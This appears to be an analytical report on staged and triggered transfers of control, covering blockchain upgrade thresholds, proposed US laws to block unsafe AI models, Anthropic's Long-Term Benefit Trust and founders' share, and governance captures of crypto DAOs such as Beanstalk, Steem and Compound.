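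The drawback of this choice was an uncertain date. If a third of the miners had left early, the remaining work would have taken 50% longer. Extra mining power could also bring the date forward, as happened before a trial on Ropsten, one of Ethereum's test networks. The total rose faster than planned, and the developers had to ask operators to override the threshold by hand. Causing an early switch on the main network would have been expensive, because mining there took enormous amounts of equipment and electricity.

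The developers judged beforehand whether the validators were ready, using trials on several test networks, and published the threshold only once they were satisfied. The software used the total difficulty only to time the change, since that number did not measure readiness. A company could not hand the AGI question to software in the same way, because no number that a computer can look up would settle it.

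Bitcoin's developers tried to measure readiness directly. BIP 9, a proposal from 2015, lets miners signal in each block that they have installed the software for a new rule. The network counts the signals in periods of 2,016 blocks, which take about two weeks. If at least 1,916 blocks (95%) in one period carry the signal, the rule takes effect one period later. If no period reaches the threshold before a deadline, usually after a year, the proposed rule fails. The threshold is high because a miner who hasn't upgraded may accept blocks that everyone else rejects.

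The trouble came with SegWit, a change to the format of transactions that fixed a known flaw and made room for more of them. Signalling began in November 2016, and by the following spring only about a third of blocks carried the signal. Many miners had the software, or could easily have installed it, but withheld the signal as a bargaining tool because they wanted larger blocks instead. Nobody could tell from the count whether a miner who didn't signal was unprepared or opposed.

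At a 95% threshold, a small share of the mining power can block a change. If 7% withholds its signal, a period will contain about 141 blocks without one, and the limit is 100. The number varies by chance from period to period, but a group of that size has a better than 99% chance of blocking the change for a whole year. BIP 9 was meant only to show who had upgraded, but it gave a veto to anyone with a modest share of the mining equipment.

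Users who were tired of waiting proposed BIP 148, under which their computers would reject any block without the SegWit signal from 1 August 2017. This threatened to split the network. Miners then adopted BIP 91, which had a lower threshold of 80%, measured over a much shorter period, and required its adopters to reject blocks without the signal. Miners soon couldn't earn anything from such blocks, so nearly every block carried the signal, and SegWit took effect on 24 August. By then the signal could overstate readiness, since a miner would set it just to get paid.

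Taproot, Bitcoin's next major change, used a 90% threshold and a window of only about three months in 2021. Miners reached the threshold, and the rule took effect that November. A short window doesn't remove the veto, but it keeps objectors from holding up a decision for a year and lets everyone try another method sooner. Anyone who asks a successor's members to confirm that they are ready should expect the same problem and decide in advance what happens if members refuse for reasons unrelated to readiness.

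### Courts and agencies

A court or a public agency, unlike an invited evaluator, can act against a company's wishes. Several bills in the US Congress would let the federal government block an AI model. They would transfer the power to stop the system, one of the five parts of control, from companies to the government. None had become law by early December 2026.

Giving the government power to stop an AI model has supporters in both parties. A bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a general duty of care (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The main disagreement is about who bears the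 burden of proof and what they must prove.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who can block it | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom the developer may pay | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Commerce must prove a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government | That the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standard to compare it with |
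| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | The developer must win approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | The model must meet government standards before the company uses or releases it |

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, to meet the trigger, a catastrophe would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would present its evidence to a federal judge in the District of Columbia, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over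 $1 billion* (2026).

The judge would have to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. That omission is hard to defend, even for someone who wants courts to be careful.

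The draft's wording about risk is also a problem, because it sets a minimum size for the harm but leaves the court to decide how likely the harm must be. A model with a 2% chance of killing a million people would cause 20,000 deaths on average, yet a judge might well find that the catastrophe was not imminent.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to how regulators handle urgent workplace dangers, and said that the thresholds came from California law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with advanced AI may be irreversible. He wants the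 government to be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. He thinks it already does this without a proper procedure, as it did with Anthropic's model Fable 5.

Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse, since it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. An agency has a stake in the decision too if it is a customer of the company or has a quarrel with it. This is a good argument for letting a court review the agency's decision quickly, but a weaker one for making the agency win in court before anything happens.

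Like the default for handover dates, the burden of proof matters most when nobody knows the answer. Suppose the government considers 100 new models. Tests show that 70 are safe and 5 are dangerous. The tests are inconclusive for the other 25, 2 of which are in fact dangerous. If the government must prove danger, it can block only the 5, and 95 models go ahead, including 2 dangerous ones. If developers must prove safety, 70 go ahead and 23 harmless models wait. The second rule is better if one dangerous release does more harm than delaying about a dozen harmless models.

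MONITOR, which Schiff introduced, would put the burden on the developer by requiring a licence for every advanced model before release. The FRONTIER Act leaves more to the government's discretion. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version in July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version let the government suspend a model's development as well as its release, and took precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explained. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

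The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Under the Act, the government could test models before a company uses them internally, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The government could also stop a model in an emergency, an authority the sponsors describe as "targeted", for cases of serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

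The choice of tester affects how much the certifier can know. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who finds an imminent danger has 72 hours to tell Commerce, but the developer chooses and may pay that evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects such auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome checks. Government testers wouldn't have that problem. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting in June on an earlier proposal, pointed out that a government checkpoint depends on the agency having enough staff and the right tools. It also suggested that government-run testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five leading companies to test.

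The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its slow start. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to a public release in less than four weeks. Until the inspectors arrive, the Secretary would have to rely mostly on what companies and their chosen evaluators disclosed when deciding whether to use the emergency power.

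Anthropic's and Mowshowitz's positions are closer than their tone suggests. An agency could have the power to block a model for 14 days on reasonable suspicion, and only a court could extend the block. The developer would have to give the agency its test results during those 14 days, so that it couldn't avoid an extension by withholding evidence. A mistaken block would cost the developer two weeks of sales if the court didn't extend it. The same design would suit a private handover clause, with an outside panel in place of the agency and an arbitrator in place of the court.

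## Transferring control in stages: the trust and the founders' share at Anthropic

In a staged transfer, the holder gives up control a piece at a time, to see how the successor copes before handing over the rest. The clearest example at an AI company is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. An early version appeared in the company's investment documents in 2021. The trust took its present form in 2023, when it received Class T shares, a special class with the power to elect directors and almost no financial value.

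*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the plan, which the three helped to draft as the company's outside lawyers. The trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and finally three, a majority. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose these directors. Anthropic picked the first five trustees for one-year terms, and since then the trustees have chosen new members themselves, after consulting the company.

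Anthropic gave two reasons for transferring control in stages. It wanted the chance to correct an experimental structure. It also thought a young company works best when few people have to agree, and that checks matter more once the company has a larger effect on society.

### What each stage added

Power on a board doesn't grow evenly with the number of seats. One director out of five can ask questions and argue, but the other four can outvote them. Changing the trust's powers in the certificate of incorporation, the company's basic legal document, required at least 75% of the board's votes. A single trust director could not have blocked such a change, because the other four directors held 80% of the votes, but two could have, because that left the others with only 60%. The third seat gave the trust's directors a majority on everything else, including the choice of chief executive.

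The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions. From July 2024, for example, Anthropic had to give the trust five days' notice before a transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes. Such notice is most useful if the trust's directors can win a vote on the matter.

### The $6 billion trigger

Under the certificate, the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the Board of Directors determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

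This clause sets a size threshold, requires the board to certify that it has been met, and adds a delay and a backstop date. The eight-month delay began with the board's finding, not the arrival of the money, so the board could have postponed the last stage by not making the finding. The 2027 backstop date limited how long it could do this.

The last stage began in November 2024, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The board must therefore have made its finding around March 2024, when it seems to have had no trust-appointed members. Amazon paid the last $2.75 billion of a $4 billion investment that same month, so the directors apparently didn't delay the finding. The money trigger started the last stage two and a half years earlier than the backstop would have.

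The trust was much slower to use its rights than to acquire them.

| Date | Seats the trust could fill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 of 5 | Planned date of the first election, which the trust missed |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | Anthropic announced the trust's first director, Jay Kreps |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Second stage began |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Last stage began |
| 14 April 2026 | 4 of 7 | Vas Narasimhan became the fourth trust director |
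| 22 May 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps resigned, leaving three |
| October 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps's seat was still empty |

With three other directors on the board, the trust first had a majority in April 2026, about 17 months after it gained the right to one. It lost that majority 38 days later. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) is the source for the date of Narasimhan's appointment, and loops is the source for the vacancy.

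The trust had trouble filling its own seats too. By the spring of 2024, two of the five trustees had left and nobody had replaced them. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained from the original five, and one seat was again empty.

Choosing directors for an AI company takes care, and a hasty choice could have been worse than an empty seat. But a trigger only gives the successor the right to fill a seat. A similar clause could set a deadline for filling each seat and name an outsider to fill it if the successor doesn't.

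### Was money a good metric?

Money raised has some advantages as a metric. Investors keep their own records of what they paid, so a company would find it hard to exaggerate the total. The total also tracks one of the pressures the trust exists to balance, since people who have invested more have more reason to demand profits.

The definition is still open to dispute. Amazon announced its investment in September 2023 but paid only $1.25 billion at first. The other $2.75 billion would have counted six months sooner under a clause based on promises than under one based on payments.

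A bigger weakness is that the sum raised doesn't measure how dangerous the models are or whether the trustees are ready. If Anthropic had funded itself mostly from sales, its models could have become very powerful while the total stayed below $6 billion, and the last stage would have come only at the backstop date. In fact the company raised money quickly. Its total had reached $141 billion by late October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the trigger fired at about 4% of that amount.

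The trigger's early firing was fortunate but made little practical difference. In May 2025 Anthropic found for the first time that it could not rule out that a model might help novices make weapons. By then the trust had held the right to a majority for six months but had not used it.

The timing of the stages also did not depend on results. The first election was eight months late, but this did not delay the second or third stage, even though the main reason to have stages is to learn from each one.

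Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 30% chance that a successor is bad, and that giving a bad one full control costs $100 million. An immediate handover then costs $30 million on average. With a trial stage, a bad successor does $10 million of damage but has an 80% chance of being found out before it gets full control. The trial also delays a good successor, which costs $5 million. The average cost falls to $12.5 million. If the successor does nothing during the trial, it does no damage but nobody learns anything about it, and the average cost rises to $33.5 million, more than with no trial.

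Each stage should therefore depend on evidence from the previous stage, such as a year with every seat filled. That condition needs protection against the current holder of control, who could otherwise delay the next stage by obstructing appointments. At Anthropic, the duty to consult the company about new trustees would have offered an opportunity to obstruct them.

### How shareholders could change the trust

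Morley and colleagues list three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one without the shareholders, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. This limit was sensible because a trust that had chosen most of the directors could otherwise have rewritten its own powers with their help. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the powers without the trustees.

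AI Lab Watch obtained the certificate from the state of Delaware and published the majorities shareholders needed to act alone. The shareholders had two routes, and either was enough if 75% of the directors also agreed.

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes within each group | More than half of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A (early investors') shares and of later investors' voting shares | 75% of the founders', 50% of the Series A and 75% of the later investors' |
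| All votes together | 75% | 85% |

The other route could require much less than 85%. Suppose the founders hold 30 of every 100 votes, the Series A investors 10 and later investors 60. Before November 2025, a coalition would have needed just over half of each group, or a little more than 50 votes in total. Afterwards, it would have needed 22.5 votes from the founders, 5 from the Series A investors and 45 from the later investors, or 72.5 in total.

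The higher majorities applied only from the first anniversary of the last stage, so shareholders had a year in which they could more easily undo the handover if the trust performed badly. The idea was good, but the trust's appointees never made up a majority of the board during that year. The easier rules expired five months before anyone could see how such a board behaved. A trial period should therefore start when the successor first uses its power, rather than when it gains the right to use it.

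Anthropic has since replaced these rules. In the version of the certificate it adopted in September 2026, loops found no way for the other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Loops concluded that any means of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published by early October.

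### The founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50, up from an offer price of $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

The listing introduced a new arrangement for the votes the trust doesn't control. Just before listing, Anthropic was to issue a single Class F share to the founders' company, the Founder LLC. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, kept the main terms of the October filing. The trust's right to elect a majority of the board has no expiry date. The founders have 50.1% of the other votes, including those for the remaining directors, and selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce that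 percentage.

Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders elected one. The founders can now decide all three seats if they agree with each other. Anthropic kept its promise to give the trust a majority of the board, but that promise did not cover the other seats, and control of those became more concentrated.

The founders have this power without a matching financial stake. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which gives the seven of them together roughly a tenth of the company. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. A sunset based on ownership, like Yelp's 10% rule, might therefore have taken effect soon after the listing. The Class F share avoids this because its votes don't depend on how many other shares the founders own.

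The company described its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), but the founders run the company that made this judgement. Extra votes also protect them from shareholders who want faster profits. Pressure from such shareholders is a danger for a company that may need to delay a model, but the founders will still have to please investors if they want to raise more money.

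### Waiting for the founders to leave

The founders' share ends 90 days after five of the seven founders have left the Founder LLC. The waiting period prevents a sudden death or a brief quarrel from ending the arrangement by accident.

This trigger fits the company's reason for having the share. If the case for founder control is that these particular people can be trusted, their power should end when they go. A fixed date might end their control while they were still useful, or leave the share in place long after most of them had gone.

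But the trigger could take a very long time to fire. If each founder independently has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that five will have left within ten years is only about 10%, and it takes nearly twenty years to reach 50%. If the annual chance of leaving is 10%, it takes between nine and ten years to reach 50%. Founders may well leave together after a dispute, which would make these estimates too long, but all seven were still members at the listing, five years after they started the company. The studies of founder control found that its average advantage had faded within about a decade.

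Control also becomes more concentrated as founders leave. A majority of the remaining founders decides how the share votes, which means four people when there are seven founders. When only three are left, two people can direct 50.1% of the votes.

If a majority of the founders can't agree, the votes of their share are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. This works as a small event trigger. If six founders remained and split three to three, public investors would decide the question until one founder changed sides. The rule gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

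The trigger depends on how many members the Founder LLC has, not on how many founders still work at Anthropic. If a founder can retire from the company and remain a member, the trigger may not be met for decades. If membership requires a job at Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust could bring the handover closer by dismissing founders, so the founders would have reason to watch those appointments.

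| Trigger for ending the share | Who could influence it | Likely timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure of five founders | The founders, by staying | Unknown, perhaps ten to twenty years | May never fire while founders live |
| A date ten years after listing | Nobody, once fixed | November 2036 | Ignores how well the founders are doing |
| A capability threshold | The company that tests the model | Could be almost immediate | The founders' company would certify the end of their own power |

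A capability threshold would have been an especially awkward trigger. On 10 November 2026, nine days before the listing, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. If the founders' control had been set to end at that point, it would have expired before it took effect. It is also unclear whether reaching such a threshold should end the founders' control or extend it, because a more dangerous model increases both the value of experienced leadership and the danger of an unchecked leader.

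The departure trigger would be stronger with a backstop date, perhaps fifteen years after the listing, so that the founders could not keep the share indefinitely by staying.

Even when the founders' share ends, public shareholders won't gain control quickly. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, as Reuters explains in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). If the board still has seven seats and the trust fills four, shareholders will choose about one director a year. Companies have used this structure to discourage hostile takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands. The structure also slows the replacement of bad directors.

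### Who could say no?

Doubts about the trust arose soon after it was created. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, focused on the shareholders' power to change the trust and on a provision that lets the company and some large shareholders "enforce" the trust agreement. This provision probably lets them sue if the trustees break the rules, not give the trustees orders. The trust exists to serve a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue, so Delaware law allows the agreement to give that right to others. How far the right extends depends on the agreement's exact terms.

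The listing has changed the main objection. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on a limited set of matters. If he is right, the founders can still take back control from the trust, provided that the employees agree. Employee consent is a weaker safeguard than an outsider's consent, because the founders run the company that employs those voters.

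Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its membership lends some support to this view. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre on AI alignment. The four serving in October 2026 came from global health, national security, central banking and physics. These backgrounds are useful for choosing directors, but they may not be enough for the trustees to judge whether a director understands a warning about a model.

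According to Popular AI, the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they depend on the directors they choose. Two of those directors, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the October filing, which is a good sign.

The trust's power to elect most of the board was supposed to limit the founders, but it has also helped one of them gain a say in nominating directors. Because of that power, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the seven founders, on that committee.

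Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who could stop Anthropic if profit and safety conflicted, and recalls what happened at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last.

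Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if its directors dismissed a founder or halted a profitable model. They would need a board majority, which the trust had for only 38 days before the October filing, and then enough staff support to keep the company working. Anthropic's employees may be able to vote with the founders, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to leave.

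## Recognising a handover that comes too early

Founders of blockchain protocols have handed over control much more often than AI companies have, so most of the evidence on premature handovers comes from them. Many worked from *Progressive Decentralization* (Walden, 2020), in which the investor Jesse Walden advised founders to give up control in three steps and suggested how to tell when each one is due.

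In the first step, the founders run everything themselves while they look for a product people want. The second begins at "early signs of product traction", such as a growing number of users and outside programmers. The founders then work in the open, pay outsiders for contributions and start to limit their own power. For example, Compound, a protocol for lending and borrowing, had begun to delay its upgrades by 48 hours so that users could object or leave. The last step is due when the community can maintain the product without the founders and there is a plan to pay for the work. The founders then give users most of the tokens, and with them majority control.

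None of these triggers has a numerical threshold, and the founders decide when each one has been met. Only the last concerns the successor's ability, and it covers whether the community can maintain the software, but not whether it can resist someone who buys enough votes to rob it. Founders also had a legal reason to hurry, because a full transfer might take their token outside securities law.

Walden warned that a transfer produces "decentralization theater" if few people take part and the project still relies heavily on its founders. In that case, it would be more honest to say openly who is in charge. In 2020 he knew of no application that had completed all three steps in order, but his firm has since said that many projects have followed the plan.

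### Beanstalk and borrowed votes

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Its users began voting on software changes soon after its launch in August 2021, so the launch itself was the only trigger for giving them control. On 17 April 2022 an attacker took out flash loans, which software grants without collateral because the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The attacker used the money to hold a large majority of the votes for a few seconds, passed a proposal that handed over the protocol's assets, and repaid the loans.

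In *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, Morris (2022) puts the loss at $182 million. In a student presentation, *The Beanstalk $BEAN exploit*, Team Loan Rangers (2023) estimates that the attacker kept about $77 million. The larger figure probably includes Beanstalk's own tokens, which collapsed in price.

Borrowed votes are dangerous because the attacker no longer holds the tokens when their price falls. Suppose it takes $300 million of tokens to control a vote, and the theft halves their price. An attacker who must keep the tokens for another week loses $150 million. An attacker who borrows the money for a few seconds at a fee of 0.1% pays $300,000 and avoids that loss.

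Anyone who read Beanstalk's voting rules could have seen the problem beforehand. CoinDesk (2022) reported that the project's leaders later admitted their vote count had no protection against flash loans. Their auditor, Omniscia, said it had checked the code before the flaw was added. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers disputed this account. Whoever is right, founders can compare the live code with the audited code before they give up control.

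Beanstalk reopened in August 2022 with part of the handover reversed. Users still voted, but a small group who jointly held the keys had to carry out the result.

### Steem and other people's tokens

Steem was a blockchain for a social network, run by 20 elected "witnesses" who added blocks to the ledger. Elections had been part of the design since 2016, so there was no separate trigger for handing control to users. But Steemit, the company behind the network, held a large share of the tokens, and users stayed in control only because the company had promised not to vote with its tokens.

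On 14 February 2020 Steemit announced a partnership with Tron, a rival blockchain, and its chairman said he had sold the company to Tron's founder, Justin Sun. Ten days later the witnesses changed the software so that Steemit's tokens could not be used to vote. On 2 March three large exchanges, Huobi, Binance and Poloniex, voted with their customers' tokens, and Sun's side replaced all 20 witnesses. Huobi and Binance denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes, and some of Steemit's staff resigned, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020).

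The takeover was complete because the voting rule let each token support up to 30 candidates at full strength, so a group with 51% of the votes could fill all 20 places.

Control was less widely spread than the twenty separate witnesses made it look. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020), which appeared just before the takeover, traced the votes for witnesses back to the token holders who cast them. It found that power was more concentrated among the holders than among the witnesses.

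Steem also required voters to lock up their tokens, which took 13 weeks to release in full. A lock-up should discourage people from damaging a network they have a stake in, but it did little to discourage the exchanges, because most of the risk fell on their customers.

Many users left, and on 20 March they started a new network, Hive, with a copy of the ledger that excluded Steemit's tokens. Those who stayed had less protection, and in May Steem's new witnesses took tokens worth about $5 million from accounts including those of prominent opponents. Copying the ledger worked as a repair because a social network consists mostly of posts and people, but it would not have recovered dollars or ETH from a captured protocol.

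### Compound's last half-hour

Compound's founders handed control to holders of its COMP token in 2020, at a time they chose. Nobody captured the vote for four years, although a software fault in 2021 was expensive. Then in July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by an investor known as Humpy, asked for 499,000 COMP, about 5% of all the tokens, worth about $24 million. The group said it would invest the tokens to earn a return for COMP holders.

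The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, The Block reported in *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how the winning group did it in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. Over four months, 29 accounts had acquired more than 560,000 COMP through four exchanges, and the group borrowed another 118,089 from Compound. About 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes.

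The opponents' mistake was probably to trust the running count. The second attempt had received about 118,500 votes in favour and 579,000 against, according to Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). On the third attempt, opponents cast 55,000 more votes than before, and the number in favour was almost exactly the same until the last half-hour. Opponents were ahead by more than five to one and had no reason to look for more votes. Pahari and colleagues think that opponents had stopped bothering to vote because two similar proposals had already failed, but the increase in votes against doesn't support this.

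A Compound proposal needed 400,000 votes in favour to be valid, and this one reached that minimum only in the final rush. Three other protocols, Angle, Origin and Frax, extend voting by two days when a proposal reaches the minimum late. Under that rule, opponents would have had two more days to find another 49,000 votes.

There were other warning signs. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Compound DAO passes $24 million proposal in alleged governance attack* notes that people had accused Humpy of similar attacks on two other protocols. Forum members knew the group was buying tokens but thought it had about 325,000, less than half the real number. Votes had also become cheaper. The winning votes represented about $33 million of COMP in July 2024, but would have cost more than $500 million at the token's peak in 2021, when it traded above $800. A successor that is safe at the handover can therefore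 become unsafe later, even if the rules don't change.

Whether this was an attack is debatable, since the group followed the rules and won. According to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*, the two sides reached a truce within days and Humpy's group gave up the grant, so Compound didn't lose the money. Token holders later voted to let a named party veto proposals.

### Arbitrum's vote after the fact

A handover can also be announced without control changing hands. In March 2023 the rollup Arbitrum gave its users a voting token, ARB, and announced that they now governed it. One of their first votes was on a package to set up the Arbitrum Foundation and give it 750 million ARB, which was 7.5% of the supply and worth nearly $1 billion. While most votes were going against the package, the foundation disclosed that it had already lent 40 million of the tokens and sold 10 million. It described the vote as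 a ratification of decisions already made.

The foundation had a practical argument, because somebody has to pay to set up an organisation before it can vote. But it could have said so in the proposal and asked for a much smaller sum. After the protests it split the package into separate votes, published a budget and agreed to release the other 700 million tokens over four years.

The token holders read the proposal and refused it, as a capable successor should. It was the foundation that wasn't ready, and the evidence was on the public ledger, which showed that the tokens had moved before the vote ended.

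### How Optimism went back

Optimism, another large rollup, recovered from a premature step without losing money. Until June 2024 only one approved party could post the results that Optimism's users needed to withdraw money. On 10 June Optimism opened its "fault proofs", which let anyone post a result or challenge a false one. Optimism's *Permissionless Fault Proofs and Stage 1 Arrive to the OP Stack* (2024) announced the change and said that an audit of the system for settling challenges would follow in July.

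After the audits found serious faults, the Optimism Foundation restored the approved party's exclusive role in August, as The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024) reported. The repair proposal, *Upgrade Proposal #10*, by Mofi, an engineer at the developer OP Labs, listed twelve problems, two of high severity. One of those two could have let an attacker defeat a correct result, but nobody had exploited any of the twelve. The repaired system reopened to everyone in September.

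Earlier decisions made this retreat possible. A reply under *Upgrade Proposal #10* pointed out that the plan voters had approved already included a switch back to the old arrangement, so nobody had to write new code or hold a vote in an emergency. The developers had also arranged audits of the safeguards before the launch, and none of the faults that auditors found later allowed anyone to bypass them. Auditing the safeguards before the rest of the system was reasonable, but waiting a few more weeks for the second audit would have avoided the episode.

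The power to go back was also divided. The foundation could act quickly on its own, but the security council could take that power away, according to Optimism's *The Fault Proof System is available for the OP Stack* (2024). Finally, users lost time but no money in the retreat. They had to restart withdrawals that were under way, so one begun six days before the repair would take 13 days in total.

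Some voters were uneasy about the repair. One objected that nobody outside OP Labs had audited the new code. Another argued that if a system often needs its fallback, users are relying on the security council. A third admitted not understanding the details and trusted the developers. A successor whose members can't judge a repair still depends on the old holder, even if the voting rules give it formal control.

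Optimism had handed over only part of the system's operation and kept the power to change the code. Beanstalk's voters could change the code and move the funds, so its attacker needed to win a vote only once.

### How many people vote, and how much power they have

The bodies that take over protocols usually call themselves decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Token holders typically vote with only about 5% of a DAO's circulating tokens, according to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), which takes the figure from earlier research.

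The best recent data come from *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, using ownership records from September 2025. In 36 of them, holders must register their tokens before voting, and on average only 21% of eligible tokens were registered. In 39 of the 48, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power.

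Exchanges held more than 10% of eligible tokens on average. If only 5% usually vote, the exchanges together could often outvote everyone else, as they did at Steem. So far they have mostly refrained from voting. Binance registered to vote at the trading protocol Uniswap in 2022, but withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake.

Votes are even more concentrated than tokens, because many token holders never vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that voters who each have more than 5% of the votes on a proposal control 76.2% of the voting power. *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (Tchuente, 2026) studied 136 DAOs between 2020 and 2022 and found that the three largest voters had 89% of the votes in the median quarter.

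Tchuente also looked for a point at which voters become overloaded. A 10% increase in proposals was associated with roughly 11% more voters up to about nine proposals a quarter, but with only 6% more above that level. This fits the idea that people can follow only so many decisions, though disputes may produce both extra proposals and unusual turnouts.

Overload can't be the whole explanation. A report on six large DAOs, covered by DL News, found that proposals fell by at least 60% in a year, yet median participation also fell in every DAO except Lido. The number of votes cast still rose in all six, probably because more holders had delegated their votes, which leaves decisions to fewer but better-informed voters.

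Low turnout makes a takeover easier, but high turnout doesn't prove that a successor is safe. Compound's disputed vote drew 13% of all COMP, well above the usual 5%, and just over half of those votes came from the side trying to get the money. The attack would have met a handover clause that required 10% turnout as evidence of healthy governance.

Lowering the minimum turnout can also make it easier to pass a bad proposal unnoticed. Participation at Arbitrum halved in a year, and in 2025 delegates considered a lower minimum so that good proposals would stop failing, according to DL News. By then Arbitrum's voting token, ARB, had lost 87% of its peak price, so a given number of votes cost about an eighth of what it had at the peak. A lower minimum would have made it even cheaper to pass a bad proposal.

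### Signs that a successor isn't ready

Founders can check for most of the weaknesses in these cases before they transfer anything.

| Sign | How to check | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| People can vote with tokens they have just bought or borrowed | Read the voting rules | Beanstalk, Compound |
| A winning vote is cheap compared with what it controls | Multiply the usual winning total by the token's price, and repeat the sum every few months | Compound |
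| Exchanges or the founding company hold more tokens than usually vote | Compare the largest accounts with past results | Steem |
| Late votes can decide the result before anyone can respond | Look for a rule that extends the vote | Compound |
| Nobody can stop a harmful proposal after it passes | Ask who can cancel it, and whether they have practised | Beanstalk, Compound |
| The live code differs from the audited code | Compare the two versions | Beanstalk |
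| The holder acts before the successor has voted | Compare the dates of payments and votes | Arbitrum |
| Voters approve changes they can't assess | Ask whether they have ever rejected or amended one | Optimism |
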